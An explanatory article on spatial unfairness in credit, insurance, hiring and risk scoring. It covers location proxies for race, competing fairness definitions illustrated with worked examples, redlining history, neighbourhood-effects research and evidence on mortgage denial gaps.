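# Spatial unfairness in lending, hiring, school admission and crime-risk prediction, and how models transfer between places

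## What is spatial unfairness?

Spatial unfairness arises when a decision about a person depends, without good justification, on where that person lives or goes. Lenders, insurers, employers, schools and courts sort people with scores or fixed rules, which often use an address or data that reveal one. A related problem arises when an institution applies a score developed using data from people in one city, state or country to people somewhere else, where it may predict less accurately or treat groups less evenly.

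In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not look at his income. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company based his score on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and gave each group points according to how common bad credit records were among its members. Finland's discrimination tribunal banned the method in 2018. It found that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, and that an urban address would have brought him more favourable treatment, though not necessarily the loan. The ombudsman who brought the case said, in a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality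 bodies, that other creditors appeared to score people in a similar way.

Wisconsin's corrections department used COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The tool turns a score into a risk category by comparing the person with a reference group. Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016) explains that until January 2016 the reference groups came from New York, Virginia, Wyoming, Michigan, Massachusetts and California. The department then switched to Wisconsin groups, the main one built from 76,776 assessments, and expected only slight changes in people's risk categories. But a new reference group does not test whether the scores predict reoffending. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (reposted by California Courts, 2024) that judges could consult COMPAS at sentencing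 but had to receive written cautions with it, including one that no validation study on a Wisconsin population had yet been completed. The state had by then used COMPAS for more than four years without finding out whether it worked as well there as elsewhere.

The Finnish complaint is about one score applied to two people with the same finances but different addresses, while the Wisconsin question is about one score applied to two populations. A lender can use location unfairly even when its score predicts very well in the place where its developers trained it. A score that doesn't use location can still fail to transfer, because people who give the same answers may face different employers, police or prices elsewhere. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) uses the term geographic distribution shift for a mismatch between the locations in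 the training data and those where a model is used.

### From records to decisions

Developers build a predictive score from records of past cases. Each record holds inputs, such as income, debts and postcode, and a label, which is the outcome they want to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm finds the formula that best reproduces the labels from the inputs. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, the formula multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The institution applies the same formula to new applicants and approves everyone who scores above a threshold it chooses. The teaching text *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* gives 0.5 as a common choice, but a lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan has reason to choose a higher threshold.

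Location can enter the formula as a raw postcode or a pair of coordinates, in which case the algorithm may learn a separate weight for each place. It can also enter as an area average, such as the median income of the applicant's census tract (a small US statistical area), so that the applicant is judged partly on a figure that describes the neighbours. Many decisions use a geographic cutoff instead of a learned formula. Shaham and Ghinita (2022), in *Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness*, separate distance-based decisions, such as a discount for customers within a certain radius of a shop, from zone-based ones, which depend only on whether a person is inside a boundary. Distance-based decisions also require a choice of how to measure distance. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of spatial fairness, point out that two homes equally far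 from a hospital by road can have very different journeys to it, depending on traffic and public transport.

A model that never receives an address can still infer location from other data. Mobile apps have made coordinates plentiful, and *Fair Spatial Indexing* (Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi, 2023) warns that these correlate strongly with traits such as race and income. Movement can reveal more than a home address does. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical group of people who spend time near the same place of worship, shop at a cheap supermarket in a poor district and visit the same block of homes each week. A loan model approves 40% of them and 60% of everyone else, although its inputs don't include religion or social class. The combination of places acts as a proxy, which is a permitted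 input that carries information about a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination).

### Measuring fairness between areas

Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods, Hillside and Riverside. Each score is an estimated probability of repayment, either 0.8 or 0.2. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Hillside | Riverside |
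|---|---|---|
| Applicants with score 0.8 (approved) | 75 | 25 |
| ...of whom repay | 60 | 20 |
| Applicants with score 0.2 (refused) | 25 | 75 |
| ...of whom would have repaid | 5 | 15 |
| All who repay or would have repaid | 65 | 35 |

The base rate is the share of a population that has the outcome, here 65% in Hillside and 35% in Riverside. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It is exact here, since in both neighbourhoods 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay and 20% of those with a score of 0.2 would. The AUC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For comparison, the New York State DCJS report *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study* gives COMPAS an AUC of 0.71 among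 New York probationers. The invented score has an AUC of 0.75 within each neighbourhood and 0.80 when the lender pools the two. The pooled figure is higher partly because the score separates Hillside residents from Riverside residents, which doesn't help the lender choose between two people in the same neighbourhood.

Accuracy and calibration are therefore equal across the two neighbourhoods, but approval rates differ. Statistical parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions, and the lender approves 75% of applicants in Hillside and 25% in Riverside. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who merit approval, here the people who would repay. The lender approves 60 of the 65 who would repay in Hillside (92%) and 20 of the 35 in Riverside (57%).

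Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, give the usual formula, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L·d(x, y). It means that the difference D between the treatments M(x) and M(y) of two people may be at most a constant L times the distance d between them. Whether the lender meets this condition depends on how we measure d. If we measure similarity by the score itself, the lender passes, because everyone with 0.8 gets a loan. If a Riverside applicant scored 0.2 partly because of their address, and the address should not count, the lender may fail.

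Now suppose the lender aims for statistical parity and approves 50 people in each neighbourhood. In Hillside it must reject 25 of the 75 high scorers. In Riverside it approves all 25 high scorers and 25 of the low scorers. If it chooses at random among applicants with the same score, it approves 40 of Hillside's 65 repayers (62%) and 25 of Riverside's 35 (71%). This satisfies parity but violates equal opportunity, and the gap now favours Riverside. Individual fairness suffers too, because a third of Hillside's high scorers are refused a loan while a third of Riverside's low scorers receive one.

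The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Call the base rate p, the approval rate among people who would repay t, and the approval rate among people who would default f. An area's overall approval rate is then pt + (1 − p)f. If two areas have the same t and the same f, their approval rates differ by (p₁ − p₂)(t − f). With base rates of 65% and 35%, t at 80% and f at 20%, the gap is 18 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f, meaning that the lender approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires only t to be the same in both areas, so a lender could combine it with parity by approving a larger share of would-be defaulters in Riverside than in Hillside.

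*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the general result for scores when base rates differ. A score can have equal distributions (parity at every threshold) and equal error rates only if it predicts nothing. It can have equal error rates and be calibrated only if it predicts every outcome perfectly. It cannot have equal distributions and be calibrated.

This conflict lay behind the best-known dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe answered that the score was calibrated, because defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate regardless of race. Both statements can be true. The score in the table is also calibrated, yet it excludes 43% of good payers in Riverside and 8% in Hillside.

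Matsui Smola and Smola also show that passing a finite checklist of criteria cannot guarantee fairness so long as the two groups' data differ, because some further criterion will always fail. They prove only that such a criterion exists, and it may be one that nobody has a reason to care about.

The same vocabulary describes poor transfer. Suppose the invented score is used in a third town, where 30 of the 50 people who score 0.8 would repay, as would 5 of the 50 who score 0.2. The AUC is 0.77, slightly higher than at home, but a score of 0.8 now corresponds to a repayment rate of 60%. A lender who checked only the ranking would miss the problem and lose money. Fairness can also fail to transfer. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models on 80,000 records from California, tuned them on three more states and set a limit on unfairness. Under one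 of the criteria tested, two standard methods for enforcing fairness exceeded that limit in every state held back for testing.

### Redlining

Unequal treatment by neighbourhood is much older than predictive models. Redlining means refusing or restricting loans, insurance or services in a neighbourhood because of who lives there, and the classic example is the US mortgage market of the 1930s. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal body founded in 1933 to refinance mortgages in default, drew colour-coded city maps of lending risk. It usually marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods red, the lowest grade, according to the Chicago Fed's *Economic Mobility Project*. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages from 1934, made its own maps, which have not survived. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) show that from its inception the FHA did not insure mortgages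 in the low-income urban neighbourhoods where the vast majority of urban Black Americans lived. Congress banned redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Historians dispute how much harm the HOLC maps themselves did. Many studies conclude that they spread and entrenched discriminatory lending. Fishback, Rose and their co-authors reply that the FHA's exclusions predate the maps and changed little afterwards, while the HOLC lent broadly in the areas it marked red. The HOLC also kept its maps from private lenders, according to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods*, and Black households received about 4.5% of its loans, against 2.5% of private mortgages. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones, because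 earlier discrimination had pushed most of them into distressed areas. Other economists look for a narrower effect in the blocks on either side of the old map boundaries, which the findings about federal lending do not rule out.

### When location may count

Spatial fairness requires that decisions not depend unjustifiably on location, but researchers disagree about what counts as unjustifiable. Lettich and colleagues treat location itself as the protected characteristic and ask for statistical parity between places. An auditor can check that without knowing anyone's race or which decisions were correct. Saxena and colleagues object that US law does not forbid decisions based on location alone, and that researchers who correct for location rarely check whether the correction helps the racial or other groups that motivated it. The objection is strong because a lender could equalise approvals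 across districts by lending to the better-off residents of each, while leaving the racial gaps within every district unchanged.

Jafta and colleagues start from the purpose of the decision. A flood insurer may charge more in a wet valley than in a desert, because flood risk depends on location. A lender that lowers a credit score because the applicant lives in a low-income neighbourhood is using geography as a proxy for economic disadvantage. Many cases fall between these two, and they argue that outcome data cannot sort them. A regulator that permits no regional differences beyond individual merit will mistake a weak local job market for discrimination, but one that permits any regional pattern will miss discrimination, because the protected group's geographic distribution is itself a regional pattern. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to declare what counts as legitimate before anyone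 looks at the outcomes.

The companion paper, *B-Fair* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026), removes the part of each applicant's recorded features that location explains before identifying comparable applicants. This treats advantages that come from location as separate from merit. A lender could object that wages from a strong local economy repay a loan as well as any other wages.

A threshold for detecting unfairness in one population may not work in another. Even a fair system produces some gaps between comparable people by chance, and the number of gaps depends on the local geography. In simulated cities, Jafta and colleagues found that an audit threshold taken from another population wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems, compared with an intended rate of 5%. Thresholds calibrated on the audited population wrongly flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%.

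## How does an address come to stand for race or income?

Where racial groups live apart, an address helps predict a person's race. A model trained on past cases learns that outcomes were worse in some neighbourhoods and lowers the scores of applicants who live there. If one group is concentrated in those neighbourhoods, its members get low scores more often than other people. This can happen even if the model has no record of anyone's race and its developers don't intend it.

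### An approval gap from a rule blind to race

Suppose areas A and B have 1,000 applicants each. Group X makes up 80% of the applicants in A and 20% in B. A lender's rule ignores group membership and approves 50% of applicants in A and 70% in B, approving both groups at the same rate within each area.

| | Area A | Area B | Both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
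| ...approved | 400 | 140 | 540 (54%) |
| Other applicants | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| ...approved | 100 | 560 | 660 (66%) |

Within each area, the lender approves group X and everyone else at the same rate, yet overall it approves 54% of group X and 66% of everyone else. This gap of 12 percentage points equals the 20-point difference between the areas' approval rates multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the share of group X that lives in area A (80%) and the share of everyone else who lives there (20%).

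That 0.6 is also the index of dissimilarity, the usual measure of segregation, on a scale from 0 to 1 (demographers usually multiply it by 100). *Less Separate, No Less Unequal* (Logan, Stults and McKane, 2022) defines it as the percentage of one group who would have to move for every area to have the same mix. Here, 600 members of group X would have to move from A to B. With more than two areas, the approval gap is at most the index times the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates.

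If segregation weakens and each area's approval rate stays the same, the racial gap shrinks. When group X makes up 60% of A and 40% of B, the lender approves 58% of group X and 62% of everyone else. When group X makes up half of each area, the racial gap disappears, although residents of A still do worse than residents of B. The address also becomes a poorer guide to race. Guessing that every applicant from A belongs to group X would be right 80% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50%. But the racial gap can return if the areas' approval rates move further apart. In the 60–40 case, approval rates of 20% in A and 80% in B would restore the full 12-point gap.

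US segregation has weakened slowly. Logan and Stults (2021), in *Metropolitan Segregation*, report that the average Black–white segregation index for metropolitan areas fell from 79 in the 1960s and 1970s to 55 in 2020. In New York, Chicago, Detroit and Newark it was still between 73 and 77. A lender that applies one rule nationwide could therefore produce a wider racial gap in approvals in Detroit than in a typical city, even if its approval rates varied just as much between neighbourhoods in both.

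### Race in neighbourhood income

A developer who is wary of postcodes may use the tract's median income instead, but this can also stand for race, because Black and white Americans with the same income tend to live in different neighbourhoods. *Separate and Unequal* (Bayer, Charles and Park, 2021) used census survey data from 2014 to 2018 to compare households earning $60,000. The white households lived in tracts with an average median income of $65,000, and the Black households in tracts averaging $53,000. In the New York area the difference was $30,000. Even if a model also receives each applicant's own income, the tract median will on average be lower for a Black applicant than for a white applicant who earns the same.

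Poverty rates show a similar pattern. In the most recent figures from Logan and colleagues, Black families with incomes above roughly $100,000 lived in tracts where 12.3% of residents were poor on average, compared with 13.3% for white families with incomes below $45,000. Across all incomes, the poverty rate in Black households' neighbourhoods was almost twice that in white households' neighbourhoods, down from 2.7 times in 1980.

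Saxena and colleagues trace much of the link between race and postcode to redlining. Bayer and colleagues argue that uncoordinated decisions by millions of households can keep neighbourhoods unequal even if no household discriminates. Most US metropolitan areas have almost no neighbourhoods with both high incomes and many Black residents (Washington and Atlanta are exceptions), so a well-paid Black family that wants both has to give one up. Housing discrimination would produce the same pattern, and researchers cannot separate it from preference using data on who lives where. Bayer and colleagues read earlier research as showing that differences in wealth account for about 30% of the racial gap in neighbourhood quality.

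### Deleting the postcode

Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for leaving the protected characteristic out of a model. The lender in the example already does this, but the 12-point gap remains. An obvious next step is to remove the area as well.

Suppose the lender deletes applicants' addresses but keeps a record of which branch each applicant used. In both groups, 90% of applicants from A and 10% of those from B use the branch in A. A new model that reproduces the old decisions as closely as it can will approve 52% of applicants at that branch and 68% at the other, because each branch serves a 90–10 mix of the two areas. Group X's approval rate rises to 56% and everyone else's falls to 64%. Almost two-thirds of the original gap between the groups remains, and adding more inputs that indicate where applicants live would bring the gap closer to its original size.

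The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) infers race from surname and address when it checks lenders for discrimination, because most lenders outside the mortgage market are not allowed to ask applicants their race. The method, described in CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014), starts with the racial make-up of everyone with the applicant's surname, then uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. In the invented example, if half the people with a surname belong to group X, an address in A raises the probability that an applicant with that surname belongs to X from 50% to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%.

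The bureau tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it knew the applicant's race. The address alone identified Black applicants with an AUC of 0.90, the surname alone with 0.87, and the two together with 0.95. For Hispanic applicants, the surname alone reached 0.93, and adding the address raised this only to 0.94. Credit models do not normally include surnames, but the test shows that one ordinary field can replace much of the information an address gives about race or ethnicity.

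Such guesses are still unreliable about individuals, and sometimes about groups. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, tried seven methods on 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had stated their race. Every method counted too many white owners and too few Black ones, and some reversed the direction of a racial gap in borrowing from online lenders. These errors are a serious problem for an auditor who needs to measure a gap, but they offer applicants less protection, because a proxy can be wrong about many people and still lower a group's approval rate, as the branch does in the example.

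Deleting addresses also has drawbacks. If the lender discards them altogether, an auditor loses one of the two pieces of information the CFPB relies on. Location can also provide information needed for a decision. Saxena and colleagues give the example of local crime rates in mortgage underwriting, although recorded crime also depends on where police patrol.

Suppose an insurer covers one home for each of the 2,000 people in the example and expects flood claims of $900 a year per home in A and $300 in B. If it charges each area its expected claims, group X pays $780 on average and everyone else pays $420. If it ignores location, everyone pays $600 and the racial gap disappears. But the 200 members of group X who live in B now pay twice their expected claims, while the 200 other people in A pay a third less than theirs. A rival that still uses location can also undercut the flat price by offering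 residents of B cover for little more than $300. Once they leave, the first insurer has to charge $900 to those who remain. The insurer can keep the flat price only if its rivals must ignore location too, or if residents of B cannot leave. A flat price also gives people less reason to avoid building in the flood zone.

### Evidence that neighbourhoods change lives

Poor neighbourhoods could predict low earnings just because people with low earnings can't afford to live elsewhere. To test whether the neighbourhood itself has an effect, researchers need to compare similar families in different places. The US housing department's Moving to Opportunity experiment made this possible by assigning housing vouchers at random. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled 4,604 families with children in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All lived in subsidised housing in census tracts where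 at least 40% of residents were poor.

One group received counselling to help them move and a rent voucher that, for the first year, they could use only in tracts with poverty below 10%. Another received an ordinary voucher without that restriction, and a control group received none. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the families to tax records to see how the children fared as adults.

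In the restricted-voucher group, 48% of children under 13 at the start had families that used the voucher. The researchers compared everyone who received the offer with the control group, because families who chose to move may have differed from those who stayed. By their mid-twenties, the younger children whose families received the offer earned $1,624 a year more than the control group's average of $11,270. If the offer did nothing for families who didn't use it, the gain for children who moved was $3,477, or 31%. The offer also raised college attendance by 2.5 percentage points, from 16.5%. The ordinary voucher reduced neighbourhood poverty by about half as much and had about half the effect on earnings, although the earnings estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

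Children aged 13 to 18 at the start did not benefit. They earned $967 less than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Adults' earnings did not improve either. The researchers suggest that each year in a better neighbourhood helps a child but the move itself is disruptive, so only younger children benefit overall. The experiment cannot prove this, because the children who moved youngest also spent longest in the new area. It also cannot show which feature of the neighbourhood mattered, because safety, housing and neighbours' education all changed together.

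Some children may have been worse off in other ways. *Early-childhood housing mobility and subsequent PTSD in adolescence*, a reanalysis of the experiment, cites a 2014 study that found post-traumatic stress disorder in 6.2% of boys in the restricted-voucher group and 1.9% of boys in the control group. The earnings result may also not hold in other countries. *Completion of secondary education among children born in deprived neighbourhoods*, a study of Amsterdam and Stockholm, cites Finnish research that found no effect of neighbourhood deprivation on schooling after accounting for family characteristics.

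Newer US evidence comes from changing neighbourhoods instead of moving families. In *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) compared 262 run-down public housing projects rebuilt under the federal HOPE VI programme with similar projects that were not rebuilt. Each year a child spent in a rebuilt project raised their household income in adulthood by about 2.8%. Average adult income in the rebuilt neighbourhoods rose by 45% relative to the comparison sites, but only because better-off people moved in. The original adult residents earned no more than before. A credit model that used average neighbourhood income would have raised the score of an original resident who stayed, although that person's finances had not changed.

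A lender may be able to infer from an adult's address where that person grew up, which does affect earnings. But the experiment found no sign that moving an adult out of a poor neighbourhood raises that adult's pay, though it could not exclude a gain of up to 12%. If an adult's current address predicts earnings, that is probably mainly because of who can afford to live there.

### Prediction and responsibility

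Jafta and colleagues contrast flood insurance with a credit penalty for living in a poor district. The contrast depends on how location is connected to the risk. A flood damages a house whoever owns it, so a buyer takes on the risk with the house and escapes it by moving away. A credit applicant's score falls because other people nearby missed their payments, and moving would raise the score without making the applicant more likely to repay.

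Mortgages are harder to classify because the house secures the loan, so a lender loses more after a default if local prices have fallen. That risk is real and depends on the location. But Saxena and colleagues cite research showing that homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for significantly less than similar homes in majority-white ones. Even a lender that estimates its potential losses perfectly could therefore pass on the effects of other people's discrimination.

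A defender of prediction would answer that the lender didn't create these conditions and only needs to know who will repay. A lender that ignores accurate information will refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to others who default, which harms those borrowers too. The opposing view is that lenders should refuse people only for something they did or could reasonably change. Applied strictly, this would rule out too much, including flood risk and income, because a family that inherits a house in a flooding valley didn't cause the floods and nobody fully controls their own income. But the concern is hard to dismiss, because the results of Moving to Opportunity suggest that part of what a person earns at 25 depends on where their parents lived when they were eight.

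Saxena and colleagues argue that poor families have so little control over their home address that it fits the legal idea of an immutable trait. US anti-discrimination law typically protects traits that people did not choose and cannot change, and courts have extended this to traits that are very difficult to change or too important to ask anyone to give up. Even a family with a housing voucher may be unable to move, because landlords in better areas often turn away voucher holders, and federal law doesn't forbid this.

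They therefore recommend that developers in fields with a history of discrimination by location protect location and race together, so that applicants who are otherwise alike receive similar decisions whatever their race and address. Where that is impractical, developers should at least treat a poor family's address as fixed, so that a system advising rejected applicants on how to qualify does not suggest that the family move. Illinois legislators have proposed banning postcodes from car insurance pricing, so the idea has some political support.

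Moving to Opportunity only partly supports the claim about poor families. Despite a subsidy and counselling, about half the families of younger children in the restricted-voucher group did not use the voucher to move, though some may have preferred to stay. The other half moved, which suggests that poor families stay where they are mainly because they lack money and help. A rule that protected everyone's address would also protect a rich household that chose a house on an eroding shore. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by limiting the claim to poor families, but the protected trait is then closer to poverty than to location.

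Their position on schools is also hard to reconcile with treating an address as immutable. They object to blurred catchment boundaries because a low-income family can now make sacrifices to live in a good district, and needs to know where the boundary is. If such families can move for a school, their address is not strictly immutable. The legal standard of great difficulty could accommodate both claims, but someone would then have to decide how great a sacrifice a lender or school may expect.

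### Objections from housing policy and cost

Some critics argue that the remedy should come from housing policy, because changing a lender's formula leaves the city segregated. The HOPE VI rebuilding programme shows that governments can change neighbourhoods. It cost $168,200 in public money per rebuilt home, and Chetty and colleagues estimate that the children who lived in each home over the first ten years will earn $218,800 more over their lifetimes, in present value. That comparison leaves out the costs to families displaced by the demolitions. Harvard Gazette's *How design of public housing can lift future prospects of children* (2026) notes that the researchers studied rebuilding because moving all of America's low-income families with school-age children would be impossible.

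Saxena and colleagues accept that better algorithms cannot replace such policies, but argue that automated decisions also shape cities. A system trained on the results of past exclusion can deepen it, and fairness constraints can limit the damage in the meantime. The slow effect of such policies supports their argument, since a child in a newly rebuilt project may not reach full adult earnings for twenty years, and that child's parents may need a loan now.

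The objection about cost is harder to answer. In the flood example, every dollar that residents of A save when the insurer ignores location comes from residents of B. Saxena and colleagues concede that fairness constraints often have a short-term cost, but argue that biased systems risk new regulation and lost trust, and that collecting fresh data from neglected districts may reveal good customers who were missing from the old data. This is a good answer if the estimate of local risk is wrong or out of date, but if it is right, as it may be for floods, new data will only confirm it and somebody still has to pay the claims. A government could let insurers charge accurate premiums and use general taxation to subsidise poor households in the flood zone. Residents of B, including the 200 who belong to group X, would then not pay for the risk in A through their own premiums.

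## Do lenders and insurers treat neighbourhoods unequally?

Location can affect a mortgage in three ways. The lender scores the applicant, and the score may reflect where that person lives or wants to buy. An appraiser values the home, and a low valuation can lead the lender to reject a loan it would have approved in another neighbourhood. The lender also chooses where to advertise and open branches, which influences who applies.

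US lenders put most applications through an automated underwriting system, a program that estimates default risk and recommends whether to approve the loan. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined applications for standard 30-year mortgages from 2018 and 2019. Nearly 90% had gone through one of three systems, run by the FHA and by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. These systems weigh credit history, debts, savings and down payment. Fair-lending rules forbid them to use race or proxies for it such as neighbourhood or zip code. An underwriter at the lender makes the final decision and can overrule the system.

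On the second route, human appraisers work alongside automated valuation models, which estimate a home's price from recent nearby sales. On the third, managers choose branch sites, but the online platforms that carry a lender's advertisements use their own models to choose who sees them.

### Refusals by census tract

US lenders must report most mortgage applications to the government, which publishes a version of the records. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) covers more than 30 million applications to buy a main home, grouped by the share of minority residents in the census tract.

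| Minority share of tract | Applications refused, 2018 | Applications refused, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 18.0% | 27.1% |
| 10–30% | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| 30–50% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
| 50–80% | 14.5% | 15.4% |
| 80% or more | 18.3% | 18.9% |

The tracts with the smallest share of minority residents had the highest refusal rate in 2024. They are disproportionately rural, and more of their applicants wanted to buy manufactured homes, which are harder to appraise and resell. Among tracts with a minority share above 10%, the refusal rate rose with that share. It was 7.5 percentage points higher in tracts with a share of 80% or more than in those with 10–30%.

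Lenders could produce most of that difference even if they ignored the neighbourhood. In 2024 they refused 12.1% of white applicants, 27.2% of Black applicants, 21.0% of Hispanic applicants and 10.1% of Asian applicants. Suppose those rates applied in every tract, applicants had the same racial mix as residents, and the three minority groups appeared in their national proportions. Lenders would then refuse 13.7% of applications in a tract with a 20% minority share and 19.4% in one with a 90% share, a difference of 5.7 points. The tract figures alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a penalty on the place from the effects of whatever causes the gaps between racial groups.

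García and Garriga found refusal rates 3 to 5 percentage points higher in low- and moderate-income tracts, even after adjusting for applicants' incomes. But the public records leave out credit scores, and people with low scores may be more likely to buy in cheaper areas.

The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Measures of Bias in Mortgage Lending* (2022) describes an attempt to measure the effect of place directly, using data from 2010 to 2017. For points across 389 metropolitan areas, the researchers compared the odds of refusal for nearby homes with those in the rest of the metropolitan area, adjusting for the applicant's sex and the ratio of loan to income. Areas where refusal odds were relatively high had larger shares of residents of colour. The researchers deliberately left out the applicant's race. They also had no credit scores, so a cluster of applicants with weak credit would look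 like redlining. Some local estimates could be very noisy, because the method required only four approved and four refused applications near each point.

### The dispute over credit scores

The news organisation The Markup published the best-known recent analysis of the public records. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes a logistic regression on 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional loans, meaning loans without government insurance. The regression used 17 variables, including income, debt and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The odds of refusal were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants, and 1.4 times as high for Latino applicants, as for similar white applicants. If lenders refused 10% of white applicants, for example, they would refuse 16.7% of similar Black applicants.

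The variables included the tract's white share and relative income, so the comparison is between applicants buying in broadly similar neighbourhoods. The gap varied between cities. The odds for Black applicants were 2.5 times those for white applicants in Chicago and 1.6 times in New York. Only 128 of the 959 areas tested gave meaningful results, mostly because the others had too few applications, so the analysis provides little evidence about smaller places.

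The industry's main objection, in the Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*, was that the analysis left out credit scores and histories. This is a serious omission, since Martinez reports that among applicants for conventional loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, the median Black applicant's score was 35 points below the median white applicant's. The association also complained that The Markup had excluded government-insured loans, which help borrowers with low scores. But Martinez found a racial gap there too, with about 65% of Black applicants and 75% of white applicants for FHA loans obtaining one, although those figures do not adjust for applicants' finances.

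Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version of the records, which includes credit scores. In their sample of nearly 9 million applications, lenders refused 18% of Black applicants, about 9 points more than white applicants. Among applicants who had received the same automated recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points after also accounting for credit score, debts, income, down payment size, lender and county. A widely cited study of Boston in the early 1990s, with similarly detailed data, had found a gap of about 8 points. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* (2022) reports that an economist at the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, also found remaining gaps of 2 to 3 points.

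Even the last 2 points may not reflect bias. Bhutta and colleagues measured how strictly each of the 100 largest lenders treated white applicants with similar recorded finances. Strict lenders had larger racial gaps, and the most lenient had gaps close to zero. We would expect this pattern if Black applicants tend to be weaker on something missing from the data, such as cash reserves, that strict lenders weigh more heavily. The test is indirect, since a lender could be both strict and prejudiced.

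García and Garriga found a much larger gap in 2024. Among applicants whom an automated system had approved, Black applicants were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be refused than white applicants at the same lender. They suspect that human discretion explains the gap. But lenders often have stricter requirements than the automated system, including higher credit scores, so applicants with the same recommendation can still differ in ways that affect the lender's decision, and García and Garriga could not compare scores. They calculate that unrecorded factors could explain the whole racial gap within lenders if they had about a third as much influence as the recorded ones. The estimate by Bhutta and colleagues is therefore better evidence about applicants with similar credit, though it predates the rise in interest rates that pushed up refusals after 2021.

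Their study tests for unequal treatment by race, not by neighbourhood, but it suggests a limit on any penalty for applying from a heavily Black neighbourhood. They compared applicants within a county without adjusting for the tract, so extra refusals in heavily Black tracts would have widened the racial gap. Suppose a county had two kinds of neighbourhood and a segregation index of 0.55, the average for US metropolitan areas. A penalty of 3.6 points in one kind would alone produce the full 2-point gap (3.6 × 0.55). A larger penalty would be possible only if something else offset its effect on the racial gap.

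The study also does not test whether lenders' neutral standards are justified. A high minimum credit score disproportionately excludes Black applicants even when the lender applies it to everyone, and Bhutta and colleagues question whether lenders need such standards when the government carries most of the risk. Lenders can sometimes find an equally accurate model with smaller gaps between groups, and changes to lending rules affect how thoroughly they must search for one.

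### Six definitions of fairness

Black borrowers are refused mortgages more often and also default more often. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) applies six definitions of fairness to the market and finds that whether it is unfair depends on the definition. The study combines confidential application records with the repayment histories of 39.3 million loans made between 2004 and 2021. It counts a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years, as 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers did.

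| Definition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal refusal rates | Lenders refuse Black applicants more often |
| Predictive parity | Equal default rates among borrowers | Black borrowers default more often |
| Marginal outcome test | Equal default rates among people who only just qualified | Black borrowers default more often, which suggests slightly easier standards for them |
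| Equalised odds | Equal treatment of people who would repay, and of people who would default | Lenders refuse Black applicants who would repay more often; they treat defaulters about equally |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal refusal rates for applicants with similar finances | Lenders refuse Black applicants more often, but the gap varies more than sixfold with the method |
| Representativeness | The same racial mix among approved applicants as among the lowest-risk ones | Lenders approve slightly more Black applicants than predicted risk would imply |

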